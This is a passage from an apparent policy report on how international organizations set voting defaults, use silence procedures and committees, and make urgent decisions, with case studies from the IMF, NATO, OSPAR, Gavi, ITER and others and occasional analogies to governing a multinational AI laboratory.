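If half the members of each council wanted an inspection and the other half did not, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because 20 or 21 votes are far too few to stop it, but the nuclear inspection would not, because 25 or 26 votes are too few to approve it. The result would be the same if half the members were in favour and the rest could not be reached.

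The 30-vote requirement was a compromise. During the negotiations in 1996, China wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have meant 34 votes, while a simple majority of all members would have been 26. Giving governments more time is also more practical in the nuclear case, because an underground explosion leaves traces for weeks, while someone can move chemicals out of a building overnight. The treaty also provides for a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, so governments would have data before they voted.

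The 96 hours would delay an inspection less than they seem to. The Director-General has to pass the request to the accused state within six hours and to all member states within 24. The accused state then has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The staff prepare the inspection without waiting for the vote, because the team must arrive no later than six days after the council received the request. If the council approves the inspection at the end of the 96 hours, the team still has two days to get there.

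Once an inspection has begun, the treaty changes the default from one step to the next.

| Decision | Time limit | Votes needed | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 96 hours | 30 in favour | no inspection |
| Continue after the first progress report | 72 hours | 26 against, to stop it | the inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 72 hours | 26 in favour | no drilling |
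| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 72 hours | 26 in favour | no extension |
| End it early, if the team recommends this | 72 hours | 34 against, to keep it going | the inspection ends |

The team sends its progress report within 25 days of the approval. Until then it may use only less intrusive methods, such as taking samples and listening for aftershocks. The inspection continues by default because the accused state's friends could otherwise end it by staying away from the vote. Drilling for radioactive samples is much more intrusive, so the treaty again requires approval from a majority of all members. An AI laboratory's member states could likewise choose a separate default for each kind of decision instead of arguing about one for the whole organization.

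Governments have tested neither of the two opening votes. In the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, no state requested a challenge inspection. The test ban treaty cannot come into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it, and several have not. The record therefore doesn't show that a council can gather 31 votes in 12 hours, or 30 in four days.

A default in favour of action is of little use if nobody starts the procedure. A government that demands an inspection accuses another in public, may have to reveal what its spies know, and may face a demand in return. Perhaps nobody has used the rule because the near certainty of an inspection has deterred violations, but it is hard to tell whether that is the reason or governments are afraid to use it. Under the test ban treaty, the council could also suspend a state's right to request inspections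 or to sit on the council if it rejected the state's request as frivolous or abusive. Some such penalty is reasonable where one state can start an expensive procedure, though it also discourages states with honest but weak evidence.

### The Seabed Authority's reversed majority

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company or government that wants to explore or mine an area submits a plan of work to the Authority. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts within the Authority, examines the plan, and then a Council of 36 member states decides whether to approve it.

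Under the 1994 agreement, if the commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A rejection also needs a majority in each of the four voting groups, called chambers, into which the agreement divides the Council. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. But if the commission recommends against the plan or makes no recommendation, the plan fails unless the Council approves it under its ordinary rules for matters of substance.

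Rejecting a plan requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each chamber, and the chamber requirement can make rejection close to impossible. Three of the chambers have only four members each, representing large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. If all four members of one of these chambers vote, a majority is three, so two states can save a plan that the other 34 want to reject.

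By 2025 the Council had used this procedure to approve about thirty contracts, all for exploration, and it does not appear to have rejected any plan that the commission recommended. This may be because the plans were good or because rejection was so difficult that opponents did not try. The reversed majority would matter much more for an application to mine commercially, because governments disagree strongly about such mining.

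The Authority also has a deadline whose default outcome is unclear. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" an application. Nauru made such a request in 2021. The two years ran out in July 2023 without regulations, and governments could not agree on whether this wording obliged the Council to approve an application or allowed it to refuse. The Council said that commercial mining should not begin without regulations and kept negotiating.

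### Twelve yes, three no and six silent

These rules are easiest to compare by counting the same replies under each. Suppose an organization has 21 member states. By the deadline, 12 have said yes, three have said no and six have not replied.

| Rule | Result | Could the six silent states have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 yes votes needed | rejected | yes, with two more yes votes |
| One objection blocks | rejected | no |
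| Seven objections block | adopted | yes, with four more objections |
| 14 objections block | adopted | no |
| Majority of the replies, with at least 11 replies | adopted | no |

The last rule is the one CERN uses for urgent contracts, applied here to 21 states. Fifteen replies are enough for a quorum, and 12 to three is a clear majority. If the six states that did not reply had all objected, there would still have been a majority of 12 to nine.

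Requiring yes votes from 14 of 21 states, or two-thirds, is slightly different from letting seven objections block a proposal. If all 21 states reply and seven object, the proposal has the 14 yes votes it needs under the first rule but fails under the second. For both rules to give the same result when every state replies, the blocking threshold has to be eight objections. The rules then differ only in how they treat silent states, which in effect vote no under the first rule and yes under the second.

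If blocking a proposal takes 14 objections, it passes even when 13 states object and none approves it. The chemical weapons rule sets a higher threshold of three-quarters, which would be 16 objections among 21 members. Such a rule makes sense only if the members have already agreed that the action should normally happen and want a safeguard against obvious abuse. For an ordinary proposal, it would leave the decision to the proposer.

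### Whether silence is consent

No-objection procedures are open to the complaint that silence is not consent. A government may be silent because it agrees, but also because the official in charge is on holiday, two ministries disagree, or the text arrived on a Friday evening. Small states are more likely than large ones to miss a deadline because they have few officials to read everything. As with informal treaty amendments, silence can count as consent only if the state knew about the decision, and sending an e-mail does not prove that it did.

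Some governments that disagree also stay silent because they do not want to object openly. Gallis, who relied mainly on interviews with officials, writes that NATO's procedure works better when only one government is opposed, because that government may keep quiet to avoid isolation. In 2003 three governments objected, so none was isolated. An article from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, describes the silence procedure as a way for NATO to adopt decisions that lack unanimous support. The number of objections is therefore a poor guide to how many governments are opposed.

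How much this matters depends on why the states are silent. In the example with 21 states, the proposal had 12 yes votes and would have reached 14 if at least two of the six silent states were in favour. If each silent state independently has an 80 per cent chance of being in favour, the same as the share of yes votes among the states that replied, the probability that at least two are in favour is 99.8 per cent. If each is as likely to be against as in favour, the probability is still 89 per cent. But if the silent states are mostly reluctant opponents, and each has only a 20 per cent chance of being in favour, it is 34 per cent. Silence is fairly good evidence of support when busy officials have nothing to add, but bad evidence when governments are under pressure.

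Defenders of the procedure can reply that governments only have to object if they want to stop a proposal, so a government can let one pass without supporting it. During the Kosovo conflict in 1999, Greece was deeply uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia, and every ally knew it. NATO did not require Greece to vote for the war, and Greece chose not to object. In a formal vote, it might have had to choose between blocking its allies and telling its own public that it supported the bombing.

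This reply is convincing where the members have agreed to the procedure beforehand, have certainly received the text and can each block it with a letter. Greece met all three conditions, so its silence was a decision by its government. The reply is much weaker where a government did not see the e-mail, or where blocking the text takes seven objections and a state does not know whether six others will object.

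Even deliberate silence makes a government harder to hold to account. A parliament can hold its government to a recorded vote, but a government that sent no letter of objection can tell its allies that it went along and its voters that it never agreed. In the 1980s, according to the Atlantic Council article, NATO sometimes let one or two governments record their reservations in a footnote while the others went ahead. This is more honest than silence and needn't take longer, but it helps only a government willing to disclose its disagreement.

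In the Kosovo war, the allies also limited the scope of each decision by agreeing beforehand to attack in three phases. The first covered air defences and other plainly military targets, the second covered bridges and fuel depots, and the third covered sites such as police headquarters in cities. NATO's council had to approve each new phase, but not individual targets. A government that had accepted the first phase had therefore not agreed to the bombing of Belgrade, and could still object before the war escalated.

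Organizations can reduce the risk of accidental silence fairly easily by having states confirm receipt. The test ban treaty requires states to acknowledge within ten days that they have received a recommendation for a technical change. An urgent procedure could require the same within an hour, by telephone if necessary, and start the response period only when enough states have confirmed. That would delay some decisions, and a state might refuse to confirm to gain time, so the rules would also have to specify when the period starts without that state's confirmation.

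## How committees and staff shape what states decide

Voting rules and deadlines determine whether a proposal passes, but somebody has to write it first. Councils rely on committees for this, and boards rely on staff. In *Competence versus control*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) call the resulting problem the governor's dilemma, where the governor is anyone who governs through somebody else. A helper's expertise, good reputation or ability to get things done makes it useful to the governor but also hard to control.

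Abbott and colleagues see this as a problem of power as well as information. A council that knew everything its director knew might still defer to him if nobody else could run the laboratory.

A committee of government officials could give states expertise without weakening their control over decisions, because its members work for the states. This would hold only if the committee did not influence the outcome in its own right.

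### Miniature councils or a logic of their own

Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*, describe two opposing views of committees of state representatives, mostly from research on the European Union. Some scholars regard these committees as "miniature Councils", whose members answer to their ministers and are loyal mainly to their own states, and so bargain just as the council would. Others think officials who meet regularly start to solve problems together and bargain less, because working on the committee changes how they see their role.

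Giesen and colleagues agree with the first group about the members but not about the result. They assume that every state has a seat, that delegates represent their governments faithfully, that the committee decides by consensus, and that the council keeps the final say. These assumptions make it hard for a committee to have any influence. Even so, they argue, it can change what the states decide, in four steps:

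1. The council gives the committee a narrow task. With only one subject to discuss, delegates have few concessions to trade. They cannot, for example, offer a vote on the budget in return for support on fishing rules.
2. Governments send experts, who can defend a country's interests better on a technical question. Once most states do this, a generalist has little chance of persuading anyone.
3. The experts agree on a proposal. They share professional standards, so they can rule out some demands as illegal, impractical or already tried without success. A government with such a demand has to compromise, change its mind or block agreement. Disputed wording goes to the council in square brackets.
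4. The council finds the proposal costly to reopen. Its members are usually senior generalists, and any change that helps one state tends to hurt another. They therefore mainly check whether their countries can accept the costs.

The committee can influence even the points it leaves open. If its findings support one side, the other side has to argue for its own interests against an agreed expert view. This gives states without a strong opinion a reason to join the side the findings support.

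The council is more likely to reject a proposal if the committee has overruled a minority, or if a state feels strongly and would rather have no agreement. Committees that want their proposals to pass must therefore look for a solution governments can accept, which may not be the best technical one.

### Who sits on the committees of twenty organizations

Giesen and colleagues collected data on twenty organizations as they stood in 2017, with 174 committees in total, to find out how common the conditions for this mechanism are. Ten of the organizations regulate finance, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and ten protect the environment, such as the bodies under the UN climate convention. Most have little or no secretariat, so any influence on decisions is less likely to come from staff.

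More than half of the committees dealt only with scientific or technical questions. Over two-thirds consisted of government experts from some or all member states, about 10 per cent of independent experts, and fewer than 20 per cent of top-level representatives. Most committees advised or prepared decisions, and about 10 per cent could take final decisions.

The supreme bodies of these organizations were very different. All of them included top-level representatives, and almost all dealt with several kinds of task or with external relations. The first two steps of the mechanism therefore seem to be common. But the data cover only the membership and mandates of committees, so they cannot show how often a committee changed a decision.

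### The dispute over the Atlantic seabed

Giesen and colleagues trace what influenced one decision by OSPAR, an organization in which 15 European states and the European Union protect the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic. OSPAR's secretariat has only 14 staff and had no significant influence on the decision.

Scientists tracked thousands of seabirds by satellite and found that millions of birds feed in an area halfway between the Azores and Greenland. BirdLife International, a conservation group, proposed protecting the area, which is larger than France. A subcommittee of national marine experts began to discuss the proposal in 2016. In 2018 OSPAR's Biodiversity Committee, which consists of mid-level government officials, unanimously endorsed the scientific findings.

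The committees settled every question except whether to protect the seabed as well as the water. France, Germany, Portugal and the Netherlands wanted to protect both. Denmark, Iceland and Norway wanted to protect only the upper part of the water, so that they could still exploit the seabed commercially. The subcommittee's agreed assessment weakened their case because it described life near the surface as "intrinsically linked to the deep-sea and the seafloor". In 2019 Norway and Iceland conceded the connection but said it was not clear enough to justify including the seabed.

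The three countries' experts continued to block agreement, and in 2020 the committee sent the question to the political level with the disputed wording in brackets. The heads of delegation could not resolve it that year. In 2021 the OSPAR Commission, the organization's council, protected the water but left out the seabed. Standard bargaining theory predicts this outcome, since the states that want the weaker measure can block a stronger one.

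However, the commission also declared in 2021 that it intended to add the seabed, and set out a timetable. It reviewed the science again and extended the protection to the seabed in 2023.

Giesen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the committees' work, which forced the three governments to argue against findings that their own experts had accepted. This is plausible, because a count of who could block whom does not explain why the governments gave way. But they may also have had little to lose, since their claims to the continental shelf bordered the protected area without overlapping it, and an OSPAR decision binds only members that do not opt out. The researchers chose the case because it fitted their theory, so it shows how a committee can influence a council but not how often this happens.

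The case also partly supports the idea of committees as miniature councils, because the Nordic experts defended their governments' position for years and the committee could not overcome their resistance by itself. The process took seven years from first discussion to final decision, so it is weak evidence of what a committee could achieve in a week.

The theory covers only committees that prepare decisions. It applies to CERN's Finance Committee when the committee recommends a budget to the Council, but not when the committee awards a contract. Giesen and colleagues expect boards that take final decisions to work quite differently, because these boards apply a policy that the states have already agreed. The best evidence on such a board comes from the IMF.

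### How often the IMF's board changes a proposal

The IMF's Executive Board acts for the Fund's governors and directs its management and staff, but relies on them for its papers. Bradley and Kelley note that the political scientist Lisa Martin treats the board as the principal, the one who gives the orders, and management and staff together as its agent.

There appears to be no published count of how often the board amends or rejects a proposal. Giesen and colleagues, citing Martin, report that the Fund's member-state bodies rarely change what staff submit. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Governance of the IMF* (2008) found that the board reviewed and approved almost every decision by management but mostly reacted to proposals. When the Fund adopted a new medium-term strategy in 2006, for example, management laid out the design and the board reviewed and approved it.

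The office returned to the subject ten years later in *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de las Casas and Abrams, 2018), which found that many directors still thought management dominated decisions. More than half of the respondents from directors' offices were dissatisfied with the board's influence over policy.

### Drafts, information and short terms

Management controls much of what happens before and after a board meeting. Any director has the right to put an item on the agenda, but several told the evaluators that this was difficult in practice. The Managing Director chairs the board and appoints its Secretary, whose department administers the agenda. Some directors told Kim and colleagues that the department mainly served management.

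After a discussion, the chair issues a "summing up" of the board's views, prepared with the Secretary's help, to guide the staff. Directors can request changes only if the record of the meeting supports them, and some complained that they were not told why their requests were rejected. Management therefore strongly influences both the question the board considers and the written version of its answer.

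Staff also know more about most cases than directors do. In 2008 the Fund had about 2,600 staff, of whom some 240 worked for the directors. Rich countries' directors usually get help from their finance ministries and central banks, but other directors mostly prepare on their own, sometimes for more than twenty countries. In 2006 only about four of the 24 directors typically attended a discussion of a single country's economy or loan, and alternates and advisers took the other seats.

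Some directors also hesitate to object. In the 2008 survey, 36 per cent of board members said they could only rarely, or only on some issues, criticize management and staff without fear of repercussions. Among directors from low-income countries, the figure was 67 per cent. A director whose country may soon need a loan has reason to avoid quarrelling with the people who will draft the loan's terms.

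Mountford (2008), in *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund*, reports that directors had on average about twenty years of experience before they joined the board. But they still have to learn how the Fund works, which board members said takes six months to a year. Median tenure was 23 months between 1990 and 2007 and had fallen to about 21 months by 2018. A typical director is therefore fully effective for only nine to fifteen months, although many have served as an alternate or adviser first.

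Chelsky and Pedraglio (2008) analysed the first survey and found that a majority of directors considered turnover excessive. In the later survey, more than 80 per cent of respondents from directors' offices wanted a minimum term, most often three years. But some board members warned that directors who stay very long can identify too closely with the staff.

### Whether staff anticipate the board

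A board that approves every proposal may still have a lot of influence. Suppose the staff want to lend a country $10 billion but learn in early talks that directors with a majority of the votes will accept no more than $8 billion. They propose $8 billion and the board approves it unchanged. The minutes would look the same if the staff had wanted $8 billion all along and the directors had had no influence.

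Approval rates therefore can't show whether staff anticipate the board's views, but other evidence suggests they do. In the 2018 survey, 90 per cent of senior staff said they consulted directors early, and three-quarters said they took the board's feedback into account at least to some extent. Kim and colleagues conclude that proposals probably lean towards the interests of the largest shareholders, because management needs a majority. In major financial crises, a small group of senior officials, often from the G7 countries, has usually worked out the deal with management before it reached the board.

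The directors' complaints are also evidence, but the survey responses are not very representative. Only 29 per cent of the people in directors' offices answered the 2018 survey, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to reply. About half of the respondents said staff followed the board's instructions adequately but often with delays.

Both readings are probably right, but for different members. Directors from large economies told the evaluators that they received enough information and could challenge staff without fear, while those from smaller constituencies said management paid them less attention. Staff have good reason to anticipate objections from the United States, whose vote could help defeat a proposal, and much less reason to do so for a director with 1.4 per cent of the votes. The states that depend most on the staff's papers therefore have the least influence over them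 while they are being drafted.

If the staff of a multinational AI laboratory cleared each proposal with the three largest contributors beforehand, the board might approve every one without changes. Its approval would show that the three governments agreed, but not that the other members had any say.

### What the IMF has tried

The Fund has spent a good deal on advisers for its directors. In 2007 the board cost $59 million, and over the previous decade its costs had been around 6 per cent of the Fund's administrative budget, compared with about 3 per cent at the World Bank. But only 15 per cent of the directors surveyed in 2008 had wide latitude to choose their senior advisers. Governments often chose these advisers, sometimes as a reward for past service.

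The workload is also uneven. Between 2008 and 2017, nine of the 24 constituencies had no country with an IMF lending programme, while one had 53 programmes. In 2014 the Fund moved some money to the offices that represent many countries, but this paid for at most two extra advisers each. Most offices did not spend their whole budget, so money may not be the main obstacle.

The Fund's board has no secretariat of its own. In both evaluations, directors questioned whether a Secretary appointed by the Managing Director could serve the board independently. Some wanted a bigger role in choosing the Secretary and the chief legal adviser. This reform would be easy to make, but the Fund has not tried it, so there is no evidence of how well it would work.

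Committees of the IMF's directors have achieved little, though in principle they could discuss a proposal without management. In 2008 management chaired two of the nine standing committees, and several others were not independent enough for open discussion. Chelsky (2008), in *The Role and Evolution of Executive Board Standing Committees in IMF Corporate Governance*, found considerable dissatisfaction with the committees despite many attempts to improve them. Ten years later all directors' offices could still attend every committee, so a committee meeting was in effect another board meeting. In 2016 some directors proposed new committees on risk and on staff matters, but neither the Managing Director nor most other directors supported the proposal.

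Informal board sessions have worked better because they let directors comment before management has settled on a proposal, when it is still easy to change. However, they leave a weaker record. After complaints about how it had handled its loan to Greece, the Fund agreed to keep transcripts of informal sessions indefinitely and make them available to directors.

In 2016 the board and the Managing Director began to assess each other's performance every year. Many directors consider this a formality, and some do not take part.

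| | 2008 evaluation | 2018 update |
|---|---|---|
| Median time served by a director | 23 months | about 21 months |
| Share of board time spent in informal sessions | 15% | 35% |
| Board respondents who said the board had and used adequate means to evaluate management | 2% | 17% |
| Board respondents who found summings-up sometimes or often vague or contradictory | more than 80% | 46% |

The survey figures are only roughly comparable because the first survey included former directors and had a response rate of 57 per cent, while the second also went to advisers and had a much lower rate. The figures suggest some progress, but even in 2018 most respondents did not think the board could evaluate management properly.

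Independent evaluation is the most ambitious of these remedies. Some directors had proposed an evaluation office by the late 1980s, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, and the Fund set one up in 2001. The board appoints the office's director for a non-renewable six-year term, so the director has no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. The office can see almost all internal documents, as its *2025 IEO Annual Report* (2025) explains, but its budget has not grown in real terms since 2010.

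The IMF's executive board has endorsed about 85 per cent of the recommendations made by the fund's Independent Evaluation Office. But an external panel that reviewed the office for the IMF in 2018 concluded that it had "too little impact" and that the board had missed an opportunity to use it for oversight. The office has since pointed to many policy changes that followed its reports, though this is an assessment of its own work.

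*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), a further external review, again called for better follow-up. IMF staff proposed the improvements, so the board still depended on staff for advice on how to act on criticism of their work. Evaluation also comes too late to change the decision it examines. It can improve the rules for the next loan, but a director who doubts a staff paper needs an adviser who can check it before the vote.

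The 2008 evaluation mainly advised the board to leave more daily business to management and concentrate on supervision. At the time, the board spent about half of its nearly 400 meeting hours a year on individual countries. Only 20 per cent of its members thought the board added significant value to the regular economic reviews, and a similar share thought it added nothing or made them worse.

Directors rejected this advice and unanimously told Kim and colleagues that the board had to stay involved in individual cases, because only there could they see whether staff were following the agreed policy. For some small countries, a board meeting is also the only international forum that discusses their economy. The directors have a point, since a board that never examined a loan would depend on management's own account of how it lends. But a board could learn much about how management lends by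 examining a sample of cases thoroughly, which would leave it more time for supervision than approving every case.

Several people interviewed for the 2018 update objected to the Managing Director both heading the staff and chairing the board. The Bank of England has barred its governor from chairing its board of directors since 2012. At the IMF, a separate chair would require amending the Articles of Agreement, so some of those interviewed suggested strengthening the role of dean instead. The dean is currently the longest-serving director. Under this proposal, the other directors could elect the dean, who would coordinate their views and chair meetings when the Managing Director is away.

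## How standing bodies performed when time was short

In spring 2020, as COVID-19 shut down much of the world economy, IMF staff expected around 80 countries to ask for emergency loans. The Fund's Executive Board could hardly spend the usual two weeks reading the papers for each request. Its response is the best documented of four cases in which a standing body had to handle urgent business. The others are from Gavi (which pays for vaccines in poorer countries), WHO and the fusion project ITER.

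### The IMF's emergency loans in 2020

The Fund already had two kinds of emergency loan, one on cheap terms for poor countries and one open to every member. A country receives the money in a single payment and has no policy conditions to meet afterwards, but the Fund limits the amount. Staff must find that the country has an urgent need and can sustain its debts, and the government must set out its policies in a letter.

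Loungani, Batini and colleagues (2023), in *The IMF's Emergency Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reviewed the response for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office. The main dates were:

- **2 March 2020:** The board had an informal briefing on the Fund's strategy, followed by two more that month.
- **4 March:** The Managing Director announced that $50 billion was available in emergency loans.
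- **6 April:** The board doubled the yearly limit on these loans to 100 per cent of a country's quota.
- **Within three months of the start of the pandemic:** 62 countries had received support, a record for the Fund.
- **October:** The board endorsed guidance on how borrowers should guard against misuse of the money.

The IMF's board also shortened its own procedure. Under *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020), directors had four business days to review the papers for an emergency loan and at least six business days' notice of the meeting. The arrangement lapsed after three months unless the board renewed it. Since 1995 the Fund has had a faster procedure, under which the board can consider a loan 48 to 72 hours after it receives the papers. This procedure has extra safeguards, such as regular briefings for the board while staff negotiate.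 The Fund used it for South Korea in 1997 and Argentina in 2018.

A request typically took three to four weeks in 2020, and the board's four days were about a quarter of that. Staff needed most of the rest to assess the country and agree on the letter, even though management had cut one of its own reviews from three days to 12 hours. A faster board would have made little difference to South Africa's request, which took 12 weeks because the two sides had to negotiate budget commitments and the government wanted to build political consensus at home.

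Before the pandemic, borrowers received emergency loans an average of three to four months after a shock. That figure includes the time before they requested the loan, so the improvement since then was probably smaller than it looks.

By the end of 2021 the Fund had approved 88 emergency loans worth $29 billion. Of the 78 countries that received them, 56 got the maximum allowed. Loungani and colleagues found that most countries received either the full amount or nothing, with little adjustment for need. Eight countries received no emergency loan because of concerns about their debts.

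The evaluators praised the Fund's speed but also found that it had drawbacks. Most of the directors they interviewed, including some from the largest shareholders, had felt poorly informed in the first months, and many members learned of the $50 billion from the news. The board doubled the loan limits with little analysis of the risk to the Fund's own finances. Many of the earliest borrowers made no specific promise to account for the money. Most made one by mid-May, but the board had already approved most of the loans when it endorsed formal guidance in October. A few countries also seem to have waited longer or received less than others in a similar position, partly because of political considerations among major shareholders.

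The same board was much slower when it had no suitable instrument ready. In 2020 staff proposed an allocation of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund can create and distribute to all its members. Some large shareholders opposed this, and members did not agree on an allocation until the summer of 2021. In September 2020 staff also suggested a new temporary lending facility for the pandemic. Many directors supported this or something similar, but the board could not reach consensus and kept using the existing types of loan.

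Three years later the directors broadly welcomed the evaluation, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2023). Management's published follow-up plan includes a crisis playbook.

### Gavi's market-sensitive decisions

Gavi is a partnership whose board includes WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and civil society groups as well as governments. Since at least 2017 it has had a small Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, which approves purchases that involve commercially sensitive information. A large board would presumably find it hard to keep its plans from manufacturers before negotiating with them.

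Gavi's *Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee Charter* (2020) extended the committee's authority to COVAX, a scheme through which countries pooled their demand for COVID-19 vaccines. The committee has up to 14 members, all from the board, and 13 of them can vote. Donor governments have three seats, and governments of countries that receive vaccines have two. If every seat is filled, seven voting members make a quorum, so four votes can be enough to approve an ordinary purchase. For COVAX business, three representatives of the scheme's participants joined the committee, and at least one of them had to be present for it to proceed.

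Committee meetings normally require five business days' notice, or two in exceptional circumstances. For urgent COVAX decisions, the chair could give less than two days' notice.

The confidentiality rules bar members from circulating the papers "in any manner or form", and the minutes go only to committee members. Taken literally, these rules stop a government's representative from sending the papers to her ministry and asking for instructions, so she must arrive with the authority to decide. The charter also requires members to act independently and be loyal to Gavi's interests. These requirements help the committee decide quickly, but they also mean a government may not know exactly what its own representative has approved.

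Gavi's statutes reserve certain powers for the full board, and the committee must report to it regularly. Gavi's *Minutes 22 March 2021* (2021) record one such report, that the committee had approved an urgent plan to share the financial risk of producing a malaria vaccine. The plan allowed manufacturing to go ahead until WHO made its recommendations and the board decided whether to support a vaccination programme. Under Gavi's *TORs COVAX AMC Engagement Group* (2021), a separate group within COVAX also received reports on the committee's decisions.

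The committee's minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how long it took to decide on a particular vaccine deal. COVAX had delivered 31.8 million doses to 57 countries by 22 March 2021, but deliveries also depended on manufacturers, regulators and donors, so the figure is weak evidence of the committee's performance. Money may have been a bigger constraint than meetings. After the pandemic, Gavi set up a $500 million First Response Fund so that money would be available immediately next time (Health Times, 2023).

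CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, uses a spending limit. Its Executive and Investment Committee meets at least monthly and can approve investments of up to $50 million, according to CEPI (2026). Members receive their papers at least two working days before a meeting. Applying a limit is simpler than deciding which purchases are sensitive, but a monthly meeting would still be slow in an emergency unless the committee called an extra one.

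### WHO's committee on health emergencies

WHO's Executive Board set up a standing committee on health emergencies in May 2022, after widespread criticism of how the world had handled COVID-19. The committee has 14 members and first met that December. It can advise the board on an emergency, and the Director-General through the board, but it cannot release money or bind member states.

The Director-General decides whether to declare an international health emergency after consulting a separate committee of experts, so he did not need the standing committee's approval to declare one over mpox in August 2024. The standing committee's work up to 2026 therefore provides little evidence of how fast a small group of states can take a political decision. The committee may give governments earlier information and a place to question management, which many IMF directors felt they lacked in March 2020.

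### ITER's project board

ITER is building a large experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute about 90 per cent of the project's value as components and buildings, which they procure through their own domestic agencies. The central organization sets the specifications but doesn't control those agencies' budgets. A change to one component can therefore raise another agency's costs, and for years ITER had no adequate way to compensate that agency.

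An outside management assessment in 2013 described ITER's decision-making as "ill-defined and poorly implemented" (quoted in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*). It found that decisions often required consensus among all seven members, which did not suit a project that needed rapid answers. The assessment team, led by William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, urged the ITER Council to start acting like a board of directors, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). A 2011 review had already raised many of the same problems.

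The reform itself took more than a year. The Council received the assessment in November 2013, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). It unanimously approved reforms at an extraordinary session twelve weeks later, as the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014) records. But the new Executive Project Board was not set up until 2015, after Bernard Bigot had become Director-General in March with an action plan that all the members had accepted.

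Bigot described the new board to the US Congress in *The ITER Project* (2016). It consisted of himself, his two deputies and the heads of the seven domestic agencies, so it was a management body rather than a committee of Council delegates. It settled technical questions where one member's components met another's, and it allocated money from a new Reserve Fund, which compensated agencies for design changes the central organization had made.

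The board met every other week, according to FESAC (2016), a US advisory committee on fusion. The committee also heard that the project cost about $1 million a day. At that rate, a technical dispute that stopped the whole project would have cost about $14 million over a two-week wait for the board, or about $180 million over the six months between regular Council meetings. Few disputes would stop everything, but even a partial delay made frequent meetings worthwhile.

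Performance improved. Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* described the project board as "functioning well". The agency's index of milestones reached on schedule rose from an average of 63 per cent in 2014 to 78 per cent in 2015. Bigot told Congress that the project had met eight of 29 new milestones by April 2016 and an independent review had found substantial improvement. The reviewers also thought the rules for the Reserve Fund were too narrow.

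It is hard to say how much of this was due to the board. In the same year, Bigot stopped any changes that affected the buildings' design, and ITER created joint teams of central and agency staff. Any of these measures could have reduced delays. The agency and Bigot were also both reporting on reforms they had helped carry out.

The Council still decided the overall schedule and cost, and it remained slow to do so. In November 2015 Bigot presented a new schedule. The Council approved the milestones for the next two years but asked for an independent review of the rest, and aimed to agree on an overall schedule in June 2016. A review released in April 2016 concluded that ITER would probably need another $5.3 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016) reported that the US Department of Energy praised the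 improved management but recommended that the next administration reconsider American membership.

In 2016 the Council postponed the reactor's first plasma, the start of its operation, from 2018 to 2025, and in 2024 ITER announced another plan, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A new Director-General had begun another round of management reform in 2022. The project board could resolve disputes between agencies faster, but it could not make the original schedule realistic or repair faulty components. More recently, ITER told the Council that it was somewhat ahead of its current schedule, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

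### Delays in national capitals

Negotiations with the government were the main cause of delay in South Africa's loan, and Eumetsat, the European organization for weather satellites, also faced delays from its member governments. Volker Thiem, then its head of administration, described the problem in *Recent Developments in EUMETSAT* (1995). Every new programme needed the unanimous approval of the member states, which numbered 17 by 1995, and many governments also had lengthy approval procedures at home. The time this took often conflicted with the schedule for building the satellites.

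More frequent council meetings would not have solved this, since a delegate cannot vote for a programme that her government has not yet approved. Eumetsat tried to use the waiting time instead:

1. It started some early work within its existing general budget.
2. If that was not enough, it proposed a smaller preparatory programme. This also required unanimity but was easier to approve quickly.
3. It opened voting on the full programme early. Some states approved at once, some voted subject to confirmation at home, and others voted later.
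4. It held consultations or a special council meeting to obtain the last few votes.

In 1994 the member states adopted Meteosat Second Generation, a series of weather satellites. Work had to start immediately or Europe risked a gap in its satellite data. Three governments had agreed in principle but still lacked formalities, such as a signature by the head of state or government. All the member states decided to start anyway and to review the matter if a formal approval failed to arrive, but all the approvals came through.

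This was a sensible way to save time, because the three governments had made their political choice and only the paperwork was missing. It would have been much riskier if they had still been undecided, since the others would have begun spending money on a programme that one state could still refuse. Thiem worked for the organization that wanted its programmes approved, so he had reason to stress the problems caused by delay. But he also thought one advantage of unanimity was that the main programmes ended up with every member's full support.

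To reduce delays from slow national approvals, Eumetsat's members agreed in 1991 to amend the treaty so that some states could start optional programmes without the rest. Four years later, five of the 17 members had still not ratified the amendment, and it could not come into force without them.

### A full membership that acted in five days

Member states can sometimes decide quickly without a small board. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mainly rich oil-importing countries, coordinates the use of their emergency oil stocks. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, all 31 members agreed to release 60 million barrels. CERN's Council, which has fewer members, took twelve days to respond to the same invasion.

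The IEA's members had done much of the work decades earlier. Net oil importers among them must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so nobody had to raise money or find oil. Ministers attended the meeting and could speak for their governments. Everyone also understood the purpose of a stock release, which the agency had coordinated several times before.

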